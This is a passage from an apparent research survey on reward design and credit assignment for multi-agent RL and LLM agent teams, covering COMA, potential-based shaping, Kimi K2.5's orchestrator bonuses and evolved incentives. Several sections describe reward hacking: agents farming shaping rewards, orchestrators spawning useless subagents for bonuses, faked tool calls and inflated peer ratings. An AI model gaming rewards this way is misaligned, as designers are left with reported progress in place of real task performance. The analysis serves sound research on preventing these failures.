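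Neither rule helps much with a target that needs two agents at once. Suppose such a target is worth 1, and each agent could instead cover a small target of its own worth 0.3. An agent that arrives alone at the joint target earns nothing, so if its partner goes there with probability $q$, its expected difference reward for going is $q$. Going is better only if $q$ is above 0.3, and early in training it may well be lower. Both agents then settle on their small targets, for a total of 0.6, and neither can improve on that alone. They can get stuck in the same way under the team reward. Subtracting a term that an agent cannot affect doesn't change which moves benefit that agent, so the difference reward keeps every poor equilibrium of the team reward.

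### Learning the counterfactual

When no simulator is available, a network can learn to estimate the missing score. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), another paper led by Jakob Foerster, introduced this approach under the name COMA. During training, one central network (the critic) sees everyone's observations and actions and learns to predict the team's return $Q(s, u)$ from the state $s$ and the joint action $u$. Each agent's advantage is then

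$$A^i(s, u) = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u'} \pi^i(u')\, Q\big(s, (u^{-i}, u')\big)$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the other agents' actions $u^{-i}$ fixed and averages over the actions $u'$ that agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by their probability under its policy $\pi^i$. This is the aristocrat utility with a learned critic in place of a known $G$.

Suppose agent 2 is on target X and agent 1 chooses between X and an empty target Y with equal probability. The team's score is 1 if agent 1 picks X and 2 if it picks Y, so the baseline is 1.5 and the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. If a third agent covers another target, both scores and the baseline rise by 1, so agent 1's advantages stay the same.

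*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting the baseline does not bias the gradient, because the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. With an accurate critic, COMA therefore updates the agents in the same average direction as the team reward would, but with less noise. In battles between small groups of units in the video game StarCraft, it trained faster and ended with better results than other multi-agent methods of the same type.

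COMA shifts the difficulty to the critic, which has to estimate the value of joint actions the team may never have tried. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions in every state. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* lists large teams as a problem for future work because central critics become harder to train. COMA also needs every agent's observations and actions during training, so it can't be used for agents whose owners won't share them.

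### Rewards along the way

If agents rarely stumble on the joint target, a designer can add an auxiliary reward for approaching it. A careless version is easy to exploit, since an agent paid for each step towards the target can walk back and forth and collect the payment repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

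$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Stepping towards the target earns a bonus, and stepping back returns it. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

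Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended this guarantee from one agent to several. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of each of agent $i$'s policies by the same constant, so its best response stays the same. This is true for every agent, so shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged, even if the agents have different potentials.

The guarantee does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the example above, both agents being at the joint target is an equilibrium, and so is each agent being at its own small target. A potential that rises near the joint target can bring both agents there often enough during early training to push $q$ above 0.3. A potential that rises near the small targets also satisfies the theorem, but it makes the worse outcome more likely. A person, or an outer loop that learns the shaping reward, still has to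 determine which equilibrium to favor.

### Lazy agents in language-model reasoning

Teams of language models usually receive one reward for a correct final answer. Some designers avoid dividing it by training only one agent and freezing the others. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when both agents in a two-agent team learn.

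They started from ReMA, an existing training method with two roles. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The two take turns, share one set of network weights and differ only in their instructions. ReMA uses a version of GRPO that gives every turn in a dialogue the same advantage, based on whether the final answer was right.

To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one step of the dialogue and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. That agent often returned blanks or summaries of what the meta-thinking agent had written, which left the meta-thinking agent to solve the problem.

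On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained team scored 75.0 per cent and the trained team 74.4. With a prompt that discouraged trivial replies, the trained team reached 75.6. The first change amounts to three problems and the second to six, too few to establish that training did harm. But training clearly did not help, and a single agent trained with GRPO scored 75.5. The measurements of influence are stronger evidence of laziness than these scores.

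Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which averages over the turns of each dialogue. Suppose two correct dialogues begin from the same starting point, and one has two turns while the other has six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short dialogue and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces the short one's turns three times as strongly. They prove that this bias persists unless the longer dialogue's raw gradient is larger by at least the ratio of the lengths. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy agent also had fewer turns, so the bias favoured them.

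The theory is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper claims that the bias also favours short dialogues among wrong answers, because training penalises them less. Its formula implies the opposite, since dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger. GRPO's positive and negative advantages also cancel within each group of attempts, so if short and long dialogues were right equally often, the division would favour neither on balance. The division can amplify an edge that short dialogues already have, but it probably could not create one.

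Removing the division helped in practice. The full repair also adds two auxiliary signals. The first is a Shapley-inspired influence score for each step, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. The second rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work and restarting when doing so makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The repaired team scored 78.4 on MATH500 (78.6 in the paper's main results table). When Zhang and colleagues restored the division, accuracy fell from 62.5 to 55.0 per cent on the AMC23 contest problems and from 52.3 to 47.9 per cent on OlympiadBench. Leaving out the influence score lowered accuracy slightly more, to 52.5 and 45.3 per cent.

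Across seven benchmarks, the repaired team averaged 58.4 per cent, against 55.1 for the single agent and 52.0 for the ordinary trained team. With a model twice the size, the repaired team again had the best average, although the single agent was slightly ahead on MATH500. One weakness of the influence score is that a confusing step can change what follows as much as a helpful one. The score therefore lacks the difference reward's guarantee that an agent's gain is also the team's.

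### Removing one model from the team

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, stayed closer to the difference reward. Their system pairs a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, with a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the same problem alone, and the Thinker's credit is the joint score minus this solo score. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker gets +1 if the Solver is right only with its reasoning, 0 if the reasoning doesn't change the score, and −1 if the Solver is right only without it. They rescale this credit before training.

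The Solver needs a different rule, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. It trains on a mixture of the joint and solo scores, which gives more weight to the joint score when the Thinker has helped in the past.

Compared with a shared reward under GRPO, this raised MATH500 accuracy for all four models tested:

| Model | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 |
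| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 |

Elsewhere the results were mixed. On AMC23, three models gained 10 points or more, while Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 57.5 to 45.0. With a different optimiser and the 7B model Olmo 3, the shared reward scored higher on MATH500, 87.0 against 84.4. Each result comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

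For each problem, the method adds four solo attempts by the Solver to the team's four joint attempts, and each solo attempt also needs checking. The shared-reward team in the comparison did not get the same amount of computation, so using the extra for more ordinary training might achieve some of the gain. Still, the method needs much less computation than Shapley credit, which would require running many subteams through long texts.

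It is also unclear why the method should help the Thinker. Li and colleagues show that subtracting the solo score leaves the gradient unbiased and reduces noise when the solo score is a better baseline than zero. But GRPO already subtracts the average score of all attempts at the same problem. The Solver's expected solo score is the same for each of those attempts, so subtracting the group average already removes it, and a separately sampled solo answer mostly adds noise. COMA avoids this because its baseline uses what the teammates did in that attempt. The improvement may instead come from the Solver's new reward, which also rewards correct solo answers.

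The trained Solvers did make some use of their partners, since removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The same paper tests a scheme that needs less computation, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. Each agent's reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is judged correct, and the ratings adjust it slightly. This scheme was competitive in some settings, but the ratings come from the agents in training, which can earn more reward by inflating them.

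### Help that nobody sees

Counterfactual methods require that a learner or its critic can connect a helpful act with its result. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) presents a small task in which that connection is very hard to make. Two agents move around a grid, and each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent that opens its own door gets a small reward, and if both doors open, both agents get a larger one. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it so the other can pick it up.

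Each agent sees only the squares next to it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has used it and dropped it there or nobody has touched it yet. This makes the drop a "hidden gift". An agent loses nothing by dropping the key, so this is not a social dilemma. Learning to drop it is difficult because the reward comes later, and only if the partner has already learned what to do with a key. The joint target poses the same problem, but here there is the added difficulty that neither agent sees the other's half of the work.

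The comparison covered nine algorithms, including COMA, value decomposition and two of its successors, and plain policy gradients. After training, agents using any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with value decomposition or its successors stopped dropping the key. Agents trained with some of the other methods learned to open their own door but then kept the key. COMA's agents occasionally dropped it, but their training became unstable and they almost never succeeded together.

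Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference. Telling them their own last action helped only the plain policy-gradient agents, which then did much better than random. Their networks had a memory, so an agent could now connect the large reward with having dropped the key earlier. COMA and the other multi-agent methods in that test still failed with the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that sharing value estimates between agents obscures the rare useful signal with noise from the agent that got nothing.

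The successful agents still performed erratically from run to run. The large reward depends on the partner's policy, which changes with every update, so Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the gradient that accounts for the partner's learning. A version that uses the agent's own policy as a stand-in for the partner's gave the steadiest results. It requires no access to the partner, but it does require knowing which part of the reward is individual and which is collective. In the expanded 2026 version of the paper, they also tested opponent shaping with the method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which reached similar typical success rates but was less stable.

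These results come from a single tiny environment, which agents that could communicate might not find hard. But the results show that methods designed for credit assignment can do worse than a plain policy gradient when the crucial action is unobserved.

The 2026 version also tested changes to the reward made by hand, using agents that could see their last action. A one-off bonus for dropping the key after opening one's own door made joint success rise faster, but a designer has to know the solution before writing that bonus. A penalty for every step an agent kept holding the key after opening its door was also meant to teach agents to drop it, but it led them to avoid the key altogether.

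## Why rewards for teams of language-model agents are set by hand

Large teams of language models also train on hand-written bonuses. The best-documented example is the agent swarm in *Kimi K2.5*, a technical report that the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in February 2026. The swarm's designers chose which behaviour earns a bonus and when the bonus ends, but the division of work among the agents was learned in training.

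### One agent learns and the rest are frozen

The swarm has one orchestrator and a varying number of subagents. The orchestrator receives the task and can either work on it directly, with tools such as web search, or create subagents and give each a subtask. Subagents created together run in parallel. Each works in its own context and sends back only its results, which the orchestrator combines.

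In the Kimi Team's design, only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training. The team chose this design to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. The orchestrator treats the subagents' reports as observations, like a page of search results, so nobody has to work out which subagent caused a wrong answer. Freezing the subagents also avoids a problem that independent learners face, which is that their teammates' behaviour keeps changing.

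The orchestrator's reward therefore depends on what the subagents do, but the subagents have no reward, so the coupling runs in one direction. Because the subagents are frozen, they cannot improve at their own work while the orchestrator trains. Even with them frozen, it is unclear whether a failure came from a bad plan or from a subagent carrying out a good plan badly. The orchestrator can learn the difference only by averaging over many attempts.

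### A reward with three terms

The orchestrator trains on

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is a bonus for starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are set by the designers.

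The bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. Suppose it solves 50 per cent of its tasks alone but only 40 per cent when it delegates, because it still divides tasks badly. Practice would raise its success rate when delegating to 70 per cent, but if it trains on the task outcome alone, it delegates less and less and never gets that practice. A bonus of 0.15 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.40 to 0.55, above the 0.50 it gets by working alone. Lazy agents can get stuck for the same reason.

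But the bonus also encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The finishing term discourages this when the subtasks are too badly chosen for the subagents to complete, but it is less effective against trivial subtasks. A subagent told to repeat a sentence will nearly always finish, so an orchestrator could earn both bonuses by assigning many such subtasks.

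The Kimi Team therefore lowers both weights to zero during training, so the orchestrator eventually trains on the task outcome alone. Potential-based shaping wouldn't need this step, because its bonuses cancel over an episode. The bonus for starting a subagent doesn't cancel, so while the weights are positive, the policy that earns the most reward can differ from the one that does the task best. OpenAI Five adjusted its team spirit during training for a similar reason, but raised it instead of lowering it.

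The timing of the bonuses probably matters. The orchestrator can fall back into working alone if they disappear before it has learned to delegate well, but it has more time to learn to exploit them if they last too long. Chenchen Zhang, an independent researcher, points out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) that Moonshot has not disclosed the exact schedule, or enough about the training for others to reproduce it.

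### Critical steps

Moonshot limits the swarm by critical steps, a measure of how long a task takes when some of the work happens in parallel. An episode consists of stages $t = 1, \dots, T$. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

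$S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$.

Suppose a task requires reading twelve sources at five steps each and then writing an answer in one step. Starting a group of subagents also takes the orchestrator one step.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 61 | 61 |
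| Three subagents read 4 sources each | 62 | 22 |
| Three subagents read 8, 2 and 2 sources | 62 | 42 |
| Twelve subagents read 1 source each | 62 | 7 |
| The same twelve, plus ten that stop after one useless step | 72 | 7 |

With a limit of 30 critical steps, an orchestrator working alone can read only five sources, while three subagents splitting the work equally can read all twelve. Delegating well therefore raises $r_{\text{perf}}$ itself, so the orchestrator is still rewarded for it after both bonuses are gone.

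The measure limits delay but not total computation, so Zhang's description of it as penalising false parallelism is only partly true. In the last row of the table, the ten useless subagents add no critical steps because they finish before the slowest of the others.

### What Moonshot leaves to training

The orchestrator learns whether and when to delegate, how many subagents to create, and what each should specialise in. Moonshot's training prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but many of them pose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

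On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent as a single agent and 78.4 per cent as a swarm. A single agent that cleared its history whenever it grew too long reached 74.9 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require a team. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 per cent. It also reached target scores in at most a third of the single agent's time, and in some cases less than a quarter. These comparisons show that the swarm is useful, but not how much the two bonuses contributed, because none of them includes a swarm trained without the bonuses.

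Moonshot's later documentation keeps the main parts of the design. *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, Kimi's help page for the next version, still describes frozen subagents and an orchestrator trained on the quality of the result, the parallelism achieved and the completion of subtasks. But it defines serial collapse differently, as handing everything to one subagent, and it says the reward is for "true parallelism", whereas the K2.5 report describes a bonus simply for starting subagents. A reward for true parallelism would be harder to game, but the difference may only be looser wording for customers. For K3, Kimi's *Agent Swarm* gives a maximum of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps and names the same training method, though the reward may have changed.

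Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, another K2.6 page, claims that the swarm's organisation "is designed by AI itself". The orchestrator does decide how to divide the work, but people set the reward and chose which agents learn.

### Eight kinds of reward

Zhang's survey sorts rewards for language-model teams into eight families. Each family either gives agents a different way to earn reward without doing the task well or makes training fail in some other way.

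| What earns reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The team's final result | Some agents contribute little and still receive the reward |
| Each agent's own result | Agents concentrate on subtasks they can easily solve |
| Performance in a role, such as planner or critic | The standards for different roles conflict |
| Intermediate steps | Agents add needless steps or exploit the model that scores them |
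| Use of tools | Agents make redundant calls or fake successful ones |
| Debate, or a verifier's judgement | Agents pad their messages, or the judge drifts together with the agents it scores |
| Orchestration, such as speed or finished subtasks | The orchestrator starts subagents that do no useful work |
| A weighted mixture of the above | One term drowns out the rest |

Rewarding intermediate steps, tool use or messages gives agents more feedback than one score at the end. But only the final result is checked against the task itself, so each added reward can steer training away from the task. Some designers reduce this risk by rewarding a tool call only when the team's final result is good. One debate method does so by scoring whether the agents settled their disagreement instead of how much they wrote.

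Zhang noticed that methods with many extra reward terms tend to have smaller reported gains than methods with few. Zhang hypothesizes that agents exploit the extra terms, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

Weighted mixtures are the most common family in the survey's collection, with 15 of 84 works. Zhang reports that people tuned the weights by hand in all 15. None had a mechanism that adjusted the weights during training in response to, say, the size of each term's gradient. The Kimi weights do change, but on a schedule the designers set.

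This is useful evidence about methods published up to 4 May 2026, but weaker evidence about the whole field. One person chose the 84 works from 116 candidates and labelled them, and Zhang warns against treating the counts as estimates of how common each approach is. The collection also includes tests, older methods and product documentation, so many of the 84 works could not have had a mixed reward to tune.

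Companies also disclose little about how they train teams of agents. Kimi is the only industrial system in the collection with a publicly described method for training its orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run several agents in parallel, but according to Zhang, neither company has publicly documented whether it trains that coordination by reinforcement learning. Any of these companies could be balancing reward terms automatically without having published the method.

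### Training the whole team at once

The Kimi Team avoided joint training partly because it is unstable. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces one source of that instability to GRPO and gives a simple fix.

Ordinary GRPO computes every agent's advantage from the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, taken over all the team's attempts at a task. But agents don't contribute equally to every attempt. A search agent, for example, may act many times in attempts that are going badly and hardly at all in the others.

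Suppose a team makes ten attempts and nine succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Every action in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.33, and every action in the failed one gets −3. If the search agent acts once in each successful attempt and three times in the failed one, the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones in its update.

Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction that is usually small, the shared baseline multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient by

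$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over that agent's own actions. For the search agent, $\mu_k$ is 0.25 and the factor is about 6.8, which makes its gradients about 2.6 times as large as at a factor of 1. Feng and colleagues prove that gradients can grow without limit if this factor does. In a group of ten pass-or-fail attempts the factor can't exceed 9, and they acknowledge that real gradients stay finite. But finite spikes can still destabilise training for the whole team.

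Their repair gives each agent its own baseline:

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The search agent's advantages become +1.73 for its action in the successful attempt and −0.58 for each action in the failed one, and the factor falls to 1. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the repair improved the accuracy of teams of Qwen models, averaged over 16 attempts, by 5.6 per cent for two-agent teams on mathematics and 15.2 per cent for three-agent teams on search. It also removed most of the gradient spikes.

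Giving each agent its own baseline stabilises training, but the reward $R$ is still one number for the whole team, so it doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Separate baselines can also discard information. If an agent acts only in failed attempts, its rewards all equal its own mean, so its advantages are zero and it learns nothing from that group. With the shared baseline, training would at least have discouraged what it did.

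### Why designers still choose the reward

Designers set rewards for teams of language-model agents by hand in large part because they already have a goal for the whole system. Moonshot, for example, owns every agent in its swarm and wants correct answers quickly. Unlike the designer of agents in a social dilemma, it has no conflicting interests to balance. If the coupling were emergent, the agents would have to rediscover a goal that the company can write down.

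That goal determines $r_{\text{perf}}$, but not how large the bonus for starting subagents should be or when it should end. Those choices depend on what the orchestrator fails to discover by itself, which a designer learns by watching training go wrong. The case for hand-writing the main objective is therefore much stronger than the case for hand-tuning the auxiliary weights.

Instability does not fully explain why designers set these rewards by hand. It helps explain why Moonshot froze the subagents, but Feng and colleagues show that small teams can learn together once each agent has its own baseline. Zhang also lists several methods that train a lead agent and its subagents together. It is unclear whether such methods would work with a hundred subagents. Even if they did, stable training would still need a reward, and in Feng and colleagues' work the designers chose the outcome reward.

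Ambiguous credit is harder to overcome, especially for the decision to start a subagent. If the orchestrator delegates and succeeds, there is no record of what would have happened if it had continued alone from the same point. Zhang argues that ordinary training records cannot show whether delegating helped unless the orchestrator sometimes makes each choice in comparable situations, or the designer adds further assumptions. GRPO allows some comparison because all attempts at a task begin from the same point, but the attempts soon diverge. An orchestrator in serial collapse never delegates, so there is nothing to compare. The hand-written bonus therefore also produces the experience needed to judge whether delegating is worthwhile.

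Better credit assignment could reduce the need for such bonuses, but few methods are available. Zhang's other survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), covers credit assignment for language models up to the end of July 2026, and only 4 of its 56 core methods are for several agents. According to the survey, it is also difficult to rerun an attempt with one decision changed. Feeding the earlier text back into a model doesn't restore the websites, files or other outside conditions the agents were working with, so a different outcome may not be due to the changed decision.

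These reruns would also take a lot of compute. According to Zhang, Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, while most academic methods use between 10 and 100 steps. GRPO commonly uses eight attempts per task, so a swarm working at that limit would take 12,000 steps to produce one group of rewards. Comparing ten sets of weights in full training runs would take ten times as much compute as one run.

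The expense of training isn't a clear reason to tune rewards by hand, though, because people also need trial runs to find good weights. It's mainly a reason to use rewards that work without much tuning. Gradually reducing the bonuses to zero probably helps, since a badly chosen weight can still slow or misdirect learning but no longer affects the reward by the end of training. The Kimi Team also saves computation by training the orchestrator with small subagents before moving to larger ones.

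People can also inspect a written reward. The designers can plot its three terms separately, and if the bonus for starting subagents rises while the task score stays flat, they have good reason to suspect spurious parallelism. They can then lower one weight without retraining a separate reward model. Mostly only the company can do this, because outsiders don't know the weights or the schedule. A written formula can also include a part that is hard to inspect, such as a score from a language model. Moonshot uses language models as judges for open-ended tasks elsewhere in K2.5's training, with several sets of criteria to make them harder to exploit.

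Rewards are also set by hand partly because there is no proven alternative. The agents of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate without any reward transfer, but only in small games, and Zhang's collection contains no comparable result for a team the size of Kimi's swarm. The closest methods in the collection build rewards from the agents' own interactions. CoMAS, for example, derives them from the agents' discussions, but people still write the rule that turns a discussion into a number.

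This absence doesn't show that emergent coupling would fail at scale. Zhang surveyed methods for training teams and didn't search specifically for agents that develop their own reward coupling. Large experiments are also rare because few organisations can afford them, so untested methods are seldom compared with ones that already work.

Tuning the weights automatically would be a smaller change. Methods such as GradNorm already balance several training objectives by comparing their gradients. Zhang found no work that had adapted these methods to teams of language models and considers doing so a realistic next step. The designer would still choose the reward terms but would no longer have to guess their weights.

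## Letting a search process choose the rewards

Tuning a few weights automatically is a limited form of an older idea, in which a search process chooses the agents' rewards by keeping the ones that lead to good behaviour.

### Two levels of learning

Write $\eta$ for the adjustable parameters of the agents' rewards. These can be a single coupling weight, the weights of a small neural network or the text of a program. In the inner loop, each agent $i$ learns a policy with parameters $\theta_i$ from its reward $r_i^\eta$. The outer loop changes $\eta$ to raise a score $J$ that a person has chosen, such as the group's total reward:

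$$\max_\eta\; J(\theta(\eta)), \qquad \theta_i(\eta) = \text{the result of training agent } i \text{ on } r_i^\eta$$

This search can be hard in the prisoner's dilemma, where two learners cooperate only if the weight $w$ on the other agent's reward exceeds 1/3. If the agents train until their policies settle, the team's total is −4 at every weight below 1/3 and −2 at every weight above it. A search that tries 0.1 and then 0.2 gets the same total both times, so the results don't indicate that a higher weight would help.

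One solution is to try many values of $w$. Another is to measure the effect of a single update. With a step size of $\alpha$, one update changes each agent's probability of cooperating by $\alpha(3w-1)$, and so changes the team's expected total by $2\alpha(3w-1)$. The change in the total increases linearly with $w$, even below 1/3, so the search can follow the gradient.

### Evolving the rewards

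Evolution keeps whichever variants score well, so it doesn't need a gradient. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes using evolution to train agents for Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The result of a five-minute game is too rare a signal to learn from directly, so each agent trained on an internal reward, a learned conversion of the points the game awards for events such as capturing a flag.

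A population of 30 agents played with and against each other, in matches that tended to group players of similar skill. Each agent's score was the probability that its team won. The outer loop replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones, and the mutations changed the internal rewards and settings such as the learning rate.

Agents trained only on winning learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players, whom the evolved agents far surpassed. Two evolved agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two humans. The evolved agents also had a new network architecture with a special memory, so the learned rewards don't fully explain their lead over the agents with hand-tuned rewards.

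Teammates in Capture the Flag win or lose together, but in a social dilemma the same kind of evolution can favour selfishness. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and one agent's evolved reward makes it cooperate while the other's makes it defect. The cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 0, so evolution copies the defector.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, found this in Cleanup and Harvest, the river and commons games from earlier sections. They added a small evolved network to each agent's own reward:

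$$r_i' = r_i + v^\top \sigma(W^\top f_i + b)$$

The vector $f_i$ lists a running total of recent rewards for each player, in which a reward loses half its weight after about 27 steps. The function $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero. Evolution sets the numbers in $v$, $W$ and $b$. When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, the networks made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest.

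Two changes fixed this. The first matched cooperative agents with each other, which requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent has been. The second gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared network that produces cooperation would score −2 and one that produces defection −4, so evolution would keep the cooperative one. Even with random partners, agents with shared networks did about as well as those trained with the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

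The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, they only had to make other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two output weights grew large with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that may discourage overharvesting. The search adapted to each game, so nobody had to choose between guilt and envy. However, every agent's rewards had to be visible to the others, and people first had to decide that the agents should share a network and that it should be scored by the group's return.

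### Following the agents' learning

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaGrad, which, unlike evolution, uses information about how an agent's policy responds to its reward. A central designer, rather than the agents themselves, gives out the rewards according to an incentive function with parameters $\eta$.

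First the agents play with the current incentives, and each makes an ordinary policy update:

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + \Delta\theta_i(\eta)$$

They then play again with the updated policies, and the designer uses the new games to compute

$$\nabla_\eta J = \sum_i \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta_i\right)^\top \nabla_{\hat\theta_i} J \;-\; \nabla_\eta \psi$$

The first factor measures how changing the incentives would have changed agent $i$'s update, and the second measures how changing that agent's policy would affect the score. The last term subtracts the cost of the incentives, $\psi$. The designer moves $\eta$ along this gradient, and the cycle repeats.

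In a test game called Escape Room, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for pulling it. With five agents, of whom two must pull, the designer's best strategy is to reward those two with slightly more than 1 each. The other three then earn 30 in total and the pullers lose 2, so subtracting the designer's rewards of about 2 leaves a score of about 26. MetaGrad reached this score, and also the best score of about 40 with ten agents and five pullers.

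A designer that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning failed in seven of eight runs. The one successful run used the same random seed as the search that chose the designer's settings. Payments change behaviour only after the agents have updated their policies, so the designer's reward in the current episode contains no information about their effect.

MetaGrad also set taxes in a simulated economy, where agents with different skills gathered resources, traded and built houses. The designer chose seven tax rates, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents. The score was productivity multiplied by the equality of the agents' wealth. When the agents started untrained, MetaGrad scored higher than both the US federal tax rates and the ordinary learning designer.

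Training went less smoothly when the agents had already learned in an economy without taxes. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, the designer taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were almost equal. This raised the score at once but discouraged the skilled agents from earning, and productivity collapsed. MetaGrad later changed the taxes and productivity recovered. The designer probably made this mistake because it looked only one policy update ahead, whereas productivity took thousands of episodes to fall.

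MetaGrad needs access to the agents' parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest using models learned from the agents' behaviour instead, but the designer would still need the authority to raise or lower every agent's reward.

### Learning rewards from ranked behaviour

Sometimes people can tell which of two outcomes is better but don't know which rewards would produce it. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) inferred a reward function from rankings of outcomes. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random around a small grid with a shared apple tree. Halfway through each episode, some apples disappeared.

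They ranked the episodes by a resilience score, which compares how the group fares with and without the disruption. The score combines four indicators (apples eaten, apples remaining, inequality and time between meals) using a harmonic mean, so one bad result counts heavily. Three indicators at 1 and one at 0.25 give a score of 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.81. The method then fits a reward function that gives the better-ranked episode of each pair a higher total reward.

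Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried 27 versions. Some of the learned rewards gave high resilience scores but made the agents so cautious that they left apples uneaten, so the researchers chose the final version by several criteria, including how much the agents earned. That version adds the inferred reward to each agent's own reward for eating and uses six handmade features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance to the nearest apple.

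With this reward, the agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of test episodes. They also ate more apples in total than agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and rewarded only for eating apples. In a larger grid, four agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 with PPO. None of the baselines used a hand-designed cooperative reward, so these results don't show that ranking episodes works better than choosing weights for the same six features by hand.

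Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, published in August, turn this kind of inference into a continuing loop. They propose regulating groups of agents with a shared reward predictor instead of only observing what emerges. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and a chosen social metric such as total harvest, equality or peace scores it.
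2. Each agent updates its policy using rewards that the predictor assigns to its own observations and actions.
3. The predictor trains on pairs of episodes so that its rewards add up to more in the episode with the better score.

If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the predicted totals for episodes $x$ and $y$, the predicted probability that $x$ is better is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

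With totals of 12 and 10, for example, the probability is 0.88. If episode $x$ is in fact worse, training lowers its total relative to the other's.

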